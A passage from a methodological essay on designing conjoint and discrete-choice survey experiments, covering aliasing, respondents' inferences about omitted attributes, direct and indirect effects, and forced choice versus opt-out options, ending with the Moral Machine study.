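| Meat (−1) | Red (−1) | Yes (+1) | 83% |

Fish and meat each win half the time, and so do white and red wine. Menus with dessert win 67 percentage points more often than menus without it. The analyst would conclude that this diner cares only about dessert.

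Every attribute in the design has this problem. The handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, writes the design as I = 123 and derives the full list of aliases from it, which shows that each attribute is indistinguishable from the product of the other two.

One remedy is to add the four missing menus, in which C equals minus A times B. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* calls this folding over. The apparent effect of dessert is its true effect plus the effect of a matching wine in the first half of the design, and its true effect minus that same effect in the second half. For this diner, the two apparent effects would be +67 and −67 points. Their average, zero, is the true effect of dessert, and half their difference, 67, is the effect of a matching wine.

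With four attributes, a designer can do better using the same eight profiles. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical stability experiment with four factors and eight runs, in which the fourth factor equals the product of the other three. In this design, no single factor is aliased with a two-factor interaction. The two-factor interactions are still aliased with one another, so the interaction of A and B looks the same as the interaction of C and D.

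Conjoint experiments that draw every attribute independently from the full set avoid aliasing. The analyst still has to look for combinations, for example by testing for interactions. Across all eight menus, fish, white wine and dessert each have an average effect of zero on the diner's choices, so someone who looked only at these averages would think the diner had no preferences.

### Guesses about what the profile leaves out

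Drawing attributes independently keeps the ones shown in a profile uncorrelated, but respondents can still guess the ones it leaves out. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) showed Americans hypothetical mayoral candidates without a party label and asked them to guess each candidate's party. Respondents took 57% of the women for Democrats, compared with 45% of the men, and 70% of Black candidates, compared with 30% of white ones.

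Suppose a group of voters ignores race and gender but is 50 points more likely to pick a candidate they think is a Democrat. If describing a candidate as a woman makes them 12 points more likely to think she is a Democrat, it raises her chance of being picked by 0.12 × 50, or 6 points. Describing a candidate as Black instead of white raises it by 20 points. In *What Have We Learned about Gender from Candidate Choice Experiments?*, Schwarz and Coppock (2022) reanalysed 67 experiments from around the world and found that being a woman gained a candidate about 2 points on average. Guesses about party could produce an effect of that size in an American sample that leaned only 17 points towards Democrats. Gender may prompt quite different guesses in other countries.

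Saltzer and McGrath (2022) found that Democratic and Republican respondents respond differently to a candidate's gender, while the respondent's own gender makes no difference. This pattern would arise if respondents used a candidate's gender to guess their party or policies, but not if women favored female candidates out of solidarity.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that such guesses violate. Let Z be the version of the question a respondent sees, and B the respondent's belief about some background feature that the attribute would not change in reality. Information equivalence requires that

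B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

They found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed. They expected respondents to behave like "realistic Bayesians", who know roughly which features go together in the world and update their beliefs accordingly. If respondents do behave this way, a survey experiment has the same confounders as a study of real cases, despite the random assignment.

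They tested this in 2015 with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. All said whether they would support using force against it. They also answered ten questions about the country's background, such as its wealth, religion and alliances. Most of the questions were about the country as it was ten years earlier, so its present government could hardly have affected the correct answers. In the basic version, the two groups differed on all ten questions. Those who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it rich, white, Christian and allied with the United States.

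Telling respondents to treat the scenario as abstract did not reduce these differences. Stating the country's military strength, trade and alliances reduced them for those features and closely related ones, but not for religion, race or oil. Dafoe and colleagues got the best results with what they call an embedded natural experiment. They described a fragile democracy whose president had been shot. In one version he died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country remained a democracy. Where a bullet lands is largely unrelated to a country's religion or wealth, so respondents had less reason to infer anything else about the country from its type of government.

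In this case, every version showed that respondents were less willing to attack a democracy. A violation of information equivalence therefore doesn't prove a result wrong, but it leaves the cause uncertain.

These remedies have problems of their own. Adding a detail can strengthen respondents' guesses about other attributes. If they learn that the country is in the Middle East, whether it is a democracy becomes an even stronger clue to its religion. An embedded natural experiment covers only cases that fit its story, here countries prone to coups, and respondents find some stories unconvincing. In another experiment, a firm gave out childcare places by lottery, yet respondents who won a place still had different beliefs about the firm from those who lost. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that winners may have assumed there were more places, which the designer could have prevented by stating the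 odds.

### Direct and indirect effects

Showing the candidate's party would spare respondents from guessing it, but it would also remove any influence race has on their choices through those guesses. Aklin and colleagues measure that influence with three separate groups of respondents. The first group chooses between candidates with no party shown, the second chooses between candidates with randomly assigned parties, and the third sees candidates with no party shown and guesses their party.

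The calculation combines picks from the second group with guesses from the third. Write t for the candidate's actual race and t′ for the race whose party guesses the analyst wants to use. The chance of a pick is then a sum over the possible parties m:

P(t, t′) = Σ P(pick | race t, party m) × P(guess m | race t′)

Suppose Democratic voters pick a white candidate 65% of the time if the candidate is a Democrat and 35% of the time otherwise. For a Black candidate, the rates are 67% and 37%. Combining these rates with the guesses reported above gives the following results.

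| Candidate's race | Party guesses used | Chance of a pick |
|---|---|---|
| White | Those for white candidates | 44% |
| White | Those for Black candidates | 56% |
| Black | Those for Black candidates | 58% |

Changing only the guesses adds 12 points, which is the indirect effect of race. Changing the candidate's race while keeping the guesses the same adds 2 points, the direct effect. The total effect is 14 points.

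Aklin and colleagues ran all three experiments in autumn 2025 with about 4,500 people. Race affected respondents' choices mostly through candidates' presumed party, which helped non-white candidates among Democrats and hurt them among Republicans. The direct effects of race were much smaller, though a few were statistically significant. Political experience had a large direct effect and almost no indirect one. Among Democratic respondents, being a police officer rather than an educator hurt a candidate both directly and through presumed party.

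Running only the two experiments in which people pick would be cheaper, but it would not show how much of an attribute's effect ran through party, because the effect can drop for another reason once the party is visible. Suppose respondents take 90% of candidates for Democrats, whether or not the candidates have held office, and experience adds 10 points to a Democrat's support but nothing to anyone else's. Without party labels, experience adds 9 points on average. If the survey labels a random half of the candidates as Democrats, experience adds 5. The effect falls by 4 points even though experience changed nobody's guess about party. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, treat this drop as a separate quantity, an "intervention effect", which analysts can estimate under weaker assumptions than an indirect effect.

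Two of the three-group method's assumptions are strong. First, among respondents with similar characteristics, those who infer a candidate's party from race must vote like the rest when they know both. Second, a party label must affect respondents as their own guess would. The group that chooses without seeing a party provides a partial test, because the calculation should reproduce its choices. The calculation overstated the total effect of race among Democratic respondents. When Aklin and colleagues adjusted for such discrepancies, the indirect effects of race shrank but generally remained significant.

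### Whether a guess can reveal a preference

A voter might pick female candidates in a survey because she prefers liberals and assumes women are liberal. If the survey stated each candidate's ideology, she would stop favoring women. Reporting that she values female candidates would therefore assign gender a weight that belongs to ideology. Anyone who relied on that report to choose for her between a conservative woman and a liberal man would wrongly favor the woman.

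The reason for a vote, however, doesn't change the election result. Many American cities leave party off the ballot in municipal elections, so voters there choose with only a name and a few facts to go on. Predicting those votes requires the total effect, which includes voters' guesses about party. An experiment that displayed the party would understate how much a candidate's race matters there. But a claim about what voters value needs at least the direct effect.

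Even a direct effect is direct only with respect to the guesses the researcher has addressed. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study by DeSante in which Americans considered welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. DeSante had added an assessment of each applicant's quality as a worker, so that any remaining difference would reflect racial animus. The assessment made respondents' beliefs about the applicants more similar, but those beliefs still differed on whether the applicant had grown up poor and was likely to have another child soon.

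The nuclear scenario has led to a similar dispute. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans who read about a democracy picture a mostly white country, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack it. Tomz and Weeks, who designed the original experiment, disagree. According to Aklin and colleagues, the dispute is partly about whether a drop in democracy's effect once respondents know the country's racial make-up counts as an indirect effect.

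Researchers can always think of something else that respondents might have guessed, and for race and gender no embedded natural experiment is available to rule out all such guesses at once. These designs can support a conditional claim, such as "gender still affected choices when respondents knew the party and the position on abortion", but not the general claim that respondents prefer women.

### The mix of profiles

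An AMCE averages over all the other attributes, so it depends on how often each combination appears. Suppose a candidate gains 8 points from being a woman if she is pro-choice and loses 4 if she is neutral or pro-life. In a survey that shows the three positions equally often, the average effect is (8 − 4 − 4)/3, which is zero. Yet women have an 8-point advantage in a party whose candidates are all pro-choice and a 4-point handicap in one whose candidates are all pro-life.

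Giving every level the same probability is standard practice. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai report in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that 88% of political science articles with conjoint experiments from 2014 to 2018 used this uniform distribution. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended the uniform distribution in 2014 as a default unless there was a strong reason to choose another.

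To see how much the mix of attributes matters, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of candidates with 13 attributes. Two thirds of the experiment's Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with only three of the 296 Republican legislators de la Cuesta and colleagues looked up on an anti-abortion group's scorecard. When every value of an attribute was equally likely, being a woman had almost no effect on support for congressional candidates (−0.09 percentage points). With a mix based on actual Democratic legislators, it raised support by 5.69 points, and with one based on Republicans it lowered support by 1.98.

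For presidential candidates, the uniform estimate was −2.42 points and the realistic mixes gave similar results. The uniform and realistic estimates differ only if the effect of gender depends on the other attributes, and here it hardly did. For Democrats running for Congress, party accounted for less than a fifth of the change, and the rest came from many small contributions.

The congressional figures come from a simulation. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with all two-way interactions to the original answers, assumed it was correct, and simulated new surveys with realistic candidates. The 95% interval for Democrats, from 4.13 to 7.25 points, therefore shows how precise such a survey would be if the model were correct. When they estimated the effects directly from the original answers, the estimates for both offices combined were close to the simulated ones, but the intervals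 were much wider and included zero for each party.

The original survey is imprecise on this point because it contains few realistic candidates. It has two positions each on immigration and defence and three each on abortion and the deficit, making 36 combinations. If a typical Republican holds one of these combinations, only one in 36 of the survey's Republican candidates will match it.

### Independent attributes or believable profiles

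A designer who copies the real mix of candidates also copies its correlations. If nearly every Republican in the survey is pro-life, respondents will almost never see the pairs that could separate the effect of party from that of abortion stance. With two attributes, a correlation of ρ multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, about five at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Measurement error also distorts the weights more when the correlation is higher. In the example of the single grader, raising the correlation between accuracy and length from 0.5 to 0.9 would give accuracy a weight of 0.16 and length a weight of 0.76.

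But drawing attributes independently can produce profiles that respondents don't believe. Dafoe and colleagues call this the plausibility constraint, and it becomes harder to satisfy with each attribute a designer adds. Their example is a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. Such a profile may lead respondents to guess at an explanation, which introduces new guesses into a design meant to prevent them.

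Removing the strangest combinations helps, but it brings back some correlation between attributes. Suppose a survey of immigrants includes doctors and farmers, with or without a degree, and the designer removes doctors without one. All the remaining doctors have degrees, but only half the farmers do. If a degree raises an immigrant's chance of being picked by 20 percentage points and respondents don't care about profession, doctors will be picked 10 points more often than farmers. The analyst can avoid this by comparing doctors only with farmers who have degrees.

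Extra attributes also compete for attention. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that a survey with few attributes exaggerates the effect of each, because it directs respondents to things they might overlook in real life. They predicted that effects would shrink or reverse as the number of attributes grew, and found support for this in existing experiments and their own. Effects could also change because respondents no longer have to guess the attributes they are shown. De la Cuesta and colleagues used an experiment by Peterson that varied how much respondents learned about candidates. They estimated that sharing the respondent's party was worth 62 points when each other attribute appeared a fifth of the time, and 38 points when it appeared four fifths of the time. Most of the drop came from showing positions on abortion and government spending, while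 showing age made little difference. This suggests that respondents had been using party to guess at policy. It doesn't rule out Fu and Li's explanation, since policy positions may also attract more attention than age.

De la Cuesta and colleagues propose three ways to build realistic profiles. A designer who knows how often each full combination occurs can draw whole profiles at those rates. A designer who knows only how common each level is can draw the attributes separately at realistic rates, which gives the right average as long as no effect depends on a combination of three or more attributes. The third way, which they call mixed randomisation, suits a study of one or two attributes. For example, the designer draws gender with equal probability and independently of everything else, then draws the remaining attributes together from real candidates. Female and male profiles then have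 the same mix of parties and policies, and most profiles resemble people who might run. But party and position on abortion are still correlated, so researchers can learn a good deal about the effect of gender but little about the separate effects of the other two.

If no real distribution exists, as with a tax plan that no government has tried, de la Cuesta and colleagues advise estimating the effects under several plausible distributions. If a weight changes sign between them, the analyst can report its sign under each.

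## Decide whether respondents may decline to choose

Even when a pair separates its attributes, a respondent may have no preference between the two options. A forced-choice question still records a pick, and the data don't show whether the respondent would rather have answered "either", "I can't decide" or "treat them the same".

### What a forced pick can hide

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, where a person has no strong reason to favour either option, from conflict, where a person has strong reasons on both sides and neither side clearly wins. In their example of indifference, a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and almost nobody cares which. In their example of conflict, it will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and many people would care enormously and still be unable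 to choose.

Dhar, in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, similarly distinguishes shoppers who don't care which product they get from shoppers who aren't ready to commit. Rating each option separately doesn't necessarily help. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, point out that researchers often mistake ambivalence for neutrality, and that the two are hard to tell apart on a single bad-to-good scale.

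A respondent may also have a firm view about the whole policy that doesn't favor either option in a single pair. Someone who thinks two districts should get equal shares of a food bank's deliveries can't express that by choosing where one truck should go.

Indecision seems to be common when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews in which Keswani and colleagues had asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person talked through three pairs. Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs on two or more pairs. One person, asked to choose between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any conversation, so 18 may be too high.

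### How a tie-break becomes a weight

Suppose a university asks 1,000 people which of two applicants should get a scholarship. The applicants differ only in sex. Of the 1,000 people, 900 think sex should make no difference, but the survey has no button for that. They need a tie-break rule, and 80% of them pick the woman, perhaps because they worry that picking the man would look sexist. The other 100 do have a preference, half for women and half for men. The woman gets 720 + 50 = 770 picks, so

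weight on being a woman = ln(0.77/0.23) ≈ 1.2

A reader would conclude that these people strongly favour women, although only 50 of them do. Other tie-break rules would give other weights.

| What the 900 do when forced | Share picking the woman | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pick the woman | 95% | +2.9 |
| 80% pick the woman | 77% | +1.2 |
| All toss a coin | 50% | 0 |
| 80% pick the man | 23% | −1.2 |

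Each respondent's opinion about scholarships is the same in every row, so the estimate measures the tie-break rule. Even the zero estimate is ambiguous, because strong but opposite preferences that cancel out would also produce it.

The error also distorts the trade-offs that analysts calculate from the weights. Suppose a second pair consists of a woman and a man whose exam mark is one point higher. The 900 now have a reason to choose, and all of them pick the man. If the other 100 ignore marks and split as before, the woman gets 5% of the picks. The log odds fall from 1.2 to −2.9, so one point has a weight of about 4.2, and being a woman seems to be worth 0.29 of a point. The fitted model predicts that a woman who is 0.2 points behind a man will get 59% of the picks. She would actually get 5%, because the 900 consider sex only when the marks are equal.

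A designer can distinguish a pure tie-break from a real preference for women by including pairs in which the other attributes, such as marks, differ very slightly. A respondent who uses gender only to break ties would choose whoever has the higher marks, whereas one who prefers women would still choose a woman with slightly lower marks.

The designer could also offer a third answer, such as "draw lots", much as critics of the Moral Machine let people say that self-driving cars should treat everyone equally. If the 900 chose it, the analyst could report that 90% of respondents wanted equal treatment and the rest were evenly divided.

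### A model of people with several priorities

Flanigan and Si modeled people whose own values can conflict. Each person has several "priorities", such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family members. Each priority ranks complete decision rules, which specify what happens in every possible case. Each priority also has a weight, and the weights add up to one.

To answer a question about one case, the person compares two rules that differ only in that case. The person works out which option each priority supports and how strongly, then multiplies by the priority's weight. The support for the first option adds up to s⁺ and the support for the second to s⁻. Two quantities then determine the person's state of mind:

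total support: r = s⁺ + s⁻

lean: κ = s⁺ − s⁻

If r is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If r is above it but the lean is less than a certain fraction of r, the person is conflicted. Otherwise the person prefers one option. In the following made-up example, the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25.

| Which to save | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indifferent |
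| Your mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.01 | Conflicted |
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Prefers the 1,000 |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the lean, so it makes the same prediction for the sandwich as for the mother. Flanigan and Si proved that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case of theirs, in which both thresholds are zero and every priority applies to each case independently of the others. An analyst who fits such a model therefore assumes that people can always choose and that their values never depend on what happens in other cases.

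### Priorities that no single pair can reveal

Suppose a food bank has two truckloads to deliver, and each can go to the North district or the South district. Ruth wants the districts to get equal shares, so she wants the trucks to go to different districts. But the survey asks only about the first truck and doesn't say where the second will go. If Ruth gives both destinations for the second truck the same consideration, her wish for equal shares supports sending the first truck North and South equally. The same is true when the survey asks about the second truck.

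Flanigan and Si call a priority that cancels out like this on every question "perfectly inseparable". They proved that removing it from a person's values would change only how consistent the person's answers look. Its weight could be anything from zero to just below one, and neither unlimited pairwise data nor a better statistical method would narrow the range, because the answers don't contain the information.

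Several familiar ideas of fairness can have this property, including proportionality, which gives each group its proper share, egalitarianism, which makes sure nobody gets too little in the long run, and equal treatment, which the 900 people in the scholarship survey believed in. Suppose Application 1 comes from a woman and Application 2 from an equally qualified man. Equal treatment requires that the same application would win if the sexes were swapped. That rules out some policies but doesn't determine which application should win.

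An analyst who misses such a priority can recommend a policy the person would hate. Suppose Ruth puts a weight of 0.9 on equal shares and 0.1 on helping North, where her family lives. Only the second priority affects her answers, so she leans towards North for both trucks, and the analyst concludes that both should go there. If each policy gets a score from 0 to 1 on each priority, Ruth values sending both trucks to North at 0.1 and sending one to each region at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

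Sometimes the priority affects the answers but the analyst misreads it. Suppose Ruth cares only about proportionality and thinks North should get 55% of the food and South 45%. With two trucks, the closest she can get is one each, and sending both South would miss her target by more than sending both North. If she judges a plan by the sum of the squared gaps between actual and ideal shares, sending the first truck North is better by 0.6 if the second goes South and worse by 0.4 if the second goes North. On average, she leans North for each truck, so an analyst who assumes she judges each truck separately would send both North.

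How far this applies to real surveys depends on what respondents assume about the details the question leaves out. The proof assumes that they treat every possible version of the rest of the policy the same way. Someone who believes that South got the last ten trucks may pick North without hesitation. The wish for equal shares then shows up in the data, but the analyst would probably mistake it for a preference for North. Exact cancellation also requires a symmetrical set-up like the one with two trucks. In less symmetrical cases, the answers may contain some information about the priority's weight, but the analyst can't interpret them without knowing that the priority exists.

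Flanigan and Si therefore propose asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. For priorities that cancel exactly, people would have to compare policies. For example, the food bank could ask Ruth whether she prefers sending every truck North or alternating.

### What forced tie-breaks do to estimated weights

Flanigan and Si also simulated the effects of indecision alone, using only priorities that judge each case separately. Their simulated people had known weights on five attributes of candidates for some benefit. A learning program based on the Bradley-Terry model chose which pairs to ask about and estimated the weights. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of true weights. When the simulated people were indifferent or conflicted, they broke the tie in one of three ways.

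| Tie-break rule | Error in the weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important attribute that settles the matter | Top attribute overweighted in 38 of 40 runs | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | Shifted towards the person's own attributes in 35 of 40 runs | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss measures how much worse the outcome is, by the person's true weights, when the estimated weights are used to choose among five candidates. It is a percentage of the gap between the best and worst candidates. The total error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. When the simulated people instead followed the Bradley-Terry model even on ties, the error was negligible.

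As with the BART forecast, wrong weights can still give good results most of the time. A developer who needs a program to choose candidates might accept an average loss of 1% or 2%, though perhaps not the occasional bad mistake. A researcher who publishes the weights as a finding about people's values has less justification for accepting wrong ones.

Coin tosses did more harm here than among the renters, whose trade-off between rent and commute hardly changed. This is probably because the simulated people tossed coins only when undecided, and the program treated their consistency as known.

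### What an analyst can learn from indecision

Letting respondents say they are undecided avoids these tie-breaks, and the answer is also informative. Suppose a renter compares a flat that costs $200 less with one that is 20 minutes closer to work. Choosing the closer flat shows that the renter values the 20 minutes at more than $200, while being undecided shows that they value them at roughly $200.

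Flanigan and Si tested this by giving the program 100 questions per person. In one setting with moderate indecision, the program's total error in the weights (at most 2) was as follows:

| How the program handled indecision | Error after 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Used reports of indecision | 0.014 |
| Forced a choice, and people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly | 0.16 |
| Dropped every question on which people were undecided | 0.34 |

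When the program used reports of indecision, the error was below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number for a survey. Dropping the undecided answers gave the worst results, partly because the remaining answers were no longer a fair sample. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict. The program also did nearly as well when it estimated the two thresholds along with the weights.

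These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si warn that real people may press the button to avoid thinking. Their program also chose its questions to get a useful mix of answers, unlike an ordinary survey with random pairs. When the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, ideal forced choices worked better.

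### How real people choose when they must

Real people don't seem to break ties at random every time. In six studies reported in *Coping with Ambivalence*, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) found that when a neutral option was removed, respondents more often favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute. This resembles the second tie-break rule in the simulation, which exaggerated the weight of the top attribute. Respondents also became more averse to risk. The effects varied with how much people enjoy thinking and tolerate ambiguity.

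Other work on forced choice, including a 2003 paper by Dhar and Simonson, has found that people who would rather opt out tend to choose at random or take the safest or least extreme option. An opt-out then doesn't draw from the two options in proportion to their shares. Suppose 60% of shoppers pick a powerful but unreliable laptop when forced and 40% pick a safe, average one. When the survey adds "neither", 30% choose it. A logit model in which everyone has the same weights implies that the two laptops lose share proportionally, leaving 42% and 28%. But if everyone who chooses "neither" had been picking the average laptop for safety, the shares are 60% and 10%, and the log odds in favour of the powerful laptop rise from 0.4 to 1.8.

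In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes that differed in diet plan, exercise plan, group size, expected weight loss and cost. Each patient answered the same nine questions twice, once as forced choices and once with "none" as a third answer. About half saw the opt-out version first.

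When patients could opt out, 21.4% did so every time. In 13 of the 18 pairs, the shares of patients that the two programmes lost to the opt-out differed by more than five percentage points. Yet the attributes ranked the same with and without the opt-out, with cost first, followed by weight loss, group size and exercise plan.

The trade-offs with money changed more. Willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the weight on cost. In the forced answers, the weights of a general exercise plan and a flexible one differed by 0.43, and the weight on €100 of cost was 0.97, so patients seemed willing to pay about €44 a year for the general plan rather than the flexible one. With the opt-out, the same calculation was 0.15 divided by 0.78, or about €19, and the difference between the two amounts was statistically significant. Willingness to pay for individual sessions and for weight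 loss was about €20 higher each with the opt-out, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Excluding the patients who always opted out made no notable difference to the results, so they don't explain the gap. Only 31% of the people invited returned the questionnaire, and Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that those who disliked lifestyle programmes were less likely to reply. If so, a fuller sample would probably have shown a larger difference between the formats.

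*An Empirical Comparison of Data From Forced vs Non-Forced Choices* (Stamuli and Ali, 2022) found a similar pattern among 561 breast-cancer patients in six European countries. Each patient made 16 choices between two treatments and no treatment, and whenever they chose no treatment, they then had to pick one of the two treatments. The attributes ranked in the same order with and without forcing, but the forced answers gave less weight to severe pain and severe loss of well-being. The trade-offs with cost changed too, so forcing did more than add noise. Willingness to pay also differed between forced and unforced choices in a study of visits to Hawaiian beaches.

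### The case against opt-outs

A "none" button gives people an easy way to avoid a hard question. Dhar showed this in an experiment with 190 marketing students, who imagined buying products such as speakers and laptops. Some saw one attractive product and could buy it or put off the decision. Others also saw a second product that was about equally attractive. Adding the second product increased the percentage who put off choosing by 12 percent, whereas the random utility model predicts a decrease.

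The students apparently hesitated because the products were so close, so an analyst who took these refusals as dislike would undervalue both. Whether the products differed on two attributes or four made no significant difference, but the effect was weaker when people first practised making trade-offs between the products and money.

Campbell and Erdem, in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments*, list many other reasons for opting out. Some respondents prefer whatever they already have, even when the alternatives are clearly better. Others don't understand the question, want to protest against it, or would rather regret doing nothing than choosing badly. In the diabetes study, patients with less education opted out more often, possibly because they found the questions harder. A survey with an opt-out can therefore end up measuring the trade-offs of people who are comfortable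 with surveys.

The diabetes patients opted out less often if they had already answered nine forced questions. Veldwijk and colleagues interpret this as a learning effect, in which practice makes the choices easier.

Opt-outs also discard information about how the two options compare. On average, 46% of the patients' answers were "none". If those answers give no information about how patients trade off attributes, a survey needs nearly twice as many answers (1/0.54) to estimate the trade-offs equally well. Flanigan and Si's simulations don't contradict this, because their simulated people used the extra answers to mark the two options as closely matched or unimportant, whereas a patient who answers "none" may clearly prefer one programme to the other but want neither.

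### Asking for a pick and then offering a way out

Veldwijk and colleagues recommend a dual-response design. For each pair, the respondent first has to pick one option and then says whether they would opt out if they could. Everybody has to compare the options, so the analyst keeps the information about trade-offs and still learns who would have declined.

This design also separates a tie-break from a preference. In the scholarship example, 770 of the 1,000 people would first pick the woman. The survey would then ask all 1,000 whether they would rather use a lottery, and 900 would say yes. The analyst could see that 80% of those 900 had picked the woman, and that the 100 who wanted to choose were evenly split. A forced question alone would show only that 77% of all respondents picked the woman.

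The breast-cancer study used the reverse order, offering the opt-out first and asking a forced question only of those who took it. This order is shorter for people who are happy to choose, but it lets respondents click "none" before comparing anything.

The two questions may still influence each other. *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) argues that a no-choice option can change people's choices even when nobody selects it. After a few pairs, respondents know they will get a chance to decline, so their first answers may differ from those in a purely forced survey.

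### Wording and modelling an opt-out

A designer first has to decide what declining means. In the diabetes and breast-cancer studies, declining meant getting no programme or no treatment, so it showed whether respondents thought either option was better than nothing. It doesn't measure indifference, since someone who liked two programmes equally would have no reason to reject both. A question about values may need different answers, such as "both are equally good", "I can't decide" or "this difference should not affect the decision". The last is a view about policy, and a "no preference" button would record it the same way as not caring.

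If the opt-out is a real alternative, respondents need to know what it involves. Veldwijk and colleagues presented it as a third programme with every attribute set to zero or "none". Campbell and Erdem also consider an opt-out with standard baseline features and one that matches each person's current situation. In their simulated survey about medicines, people with identical tastes opted out 45% of the time when all the opt-out's attributes were zero, but only 21% of the time when it had the baseline features, which included side effects and a small cost. Readers therefore need to know how the opt-out was worded to interpret an opt-out rate.

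The simplest model treats the opt-out as a third option with its own constant, γ. If its attributes are all zero, the chance of picking option A over option B and the opt-out is

P(A) = exp(V_A)/(exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(γ))

A higher γ means that respondents opt out more often for reasons the attributes don't explain. Those reasons include habit, confusion and anything missing from the descriptions, so γ doesn't measure only how much people like the opt-out.

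Campbell and Erdem describe two alternative models. The first, a nested logit, allows the random parts of utility for A and B to be correlated, which makes sense if someone who likes one new medicine tends to like the other. The second has three hidden groups of respondents. One group considers only the opt-out, another never considers it, and the third compares everything. In simulated data where these groups made up 30%, 20% and 50% of respondents, the model with groups fitted far better than both the nested model and the model with a constant.

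Sorting people into such groups by their answers alone can misclassify them. In one version of the simulation, 32% of respondents never chose the opt-out, but only 20% had ruled it out in advance. The others had preferred another option each time. Campbell and Erdem show that using the wrong model can distort estimates of willingness to pay and market share, and they recommend comparing several models.

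In their basic form, none of these models lets the opt-out take a larger proportion of A's share than of B's. The analyst can allow for such a difference by letting weights vary between people, as Veldwijk and colleagues did for two of their weights. In their data, the constant for joining any programme averaged −0.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Some patients would join almost any programme and others almost none, so a single average would describe few of them.

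### When forcing a choice is justified

A survey needs an opt-out if it aims to predict how many people will take up a programme they are free to refuse. A forced choice makes more sense when the real decision is forced. For example, a hospital with one kidney and two equally suitable patients has to give it to one of them, so a forced question may predict whom people would choose. Some answers will only break ties, which is appropriate because some of the real decisions will too. If the hospital could draw lots, the survey should offer that option as well.

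Campbell and Erdem say that an opt-out may be unnecessary when researchers mainly want to compare attributes or estimate trade-offs. The patient studies support this for ranking attributes, but they support it less well for trade-offs, because the value of an exercise plan more than halved when patients could decline. A researcher who plans to publish an amount of money or an exchange rate has good reason to use the dual-response design.

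A forced question can support claims about what people value only if there is other evidence that respondents had a preference. Researchers can get some of this evidence from a small pilot survey by including a "treat both alike" answer and counting how many people choose it. They can also randomly assign respondents in the main survey to a format that forces a choice or one that doesn't. Miller and Ziegler (2022) designed such a test for the AMCE, based on an earlier experiment in which people chose between news stories. Some respondents have to pick a story from each pair, while others may abstain. Because the format is random, the analyst can attribute any systematic difference between the two sets of estimates to the forcing.

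## The Moral Machine dispute as a worked case

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. Researchers have checked the well-known weights inferred from these forced choices against several other formats, most of which let people decline to favor either side. Some weights stayed similar, but others fell almost to zero once people could ask for equal treatment.

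### What visitors chose between

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39.61 million decisions collected through a website from people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers launched the site in June 2016 and hoped that visitors would spread the word. Each screen shows a self-driving car that can't avoid a fatal accident. One group dies if the car stays on course, and another dies if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they judge better. A session has 13 such pairs.

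The pairs vary nine attributes. Six describe the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

In most pairs, the nine attributes don't all vary freely. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that each session has two pairs for each of the six character attributes, plus one random pair. In a gender pair, each woman is matched with a man of the same kind, such as a female doctor with a male doctor, so only gender and the situation can differ. Age pairs work the same way. In a pair about numbers, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one and up to four more. Visitors therefore never had to choose between one child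 and several elderly people, except possibly in the random pair.

The conjoint analysis produced an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each attribute. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine.

| Whom visitors spared more often | AMCE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 58 |
| The larger group | 51 |
| The young rather than the old | 49 |
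| Pedestrians crossing legally | 35 |
| People of higher status | 35 |
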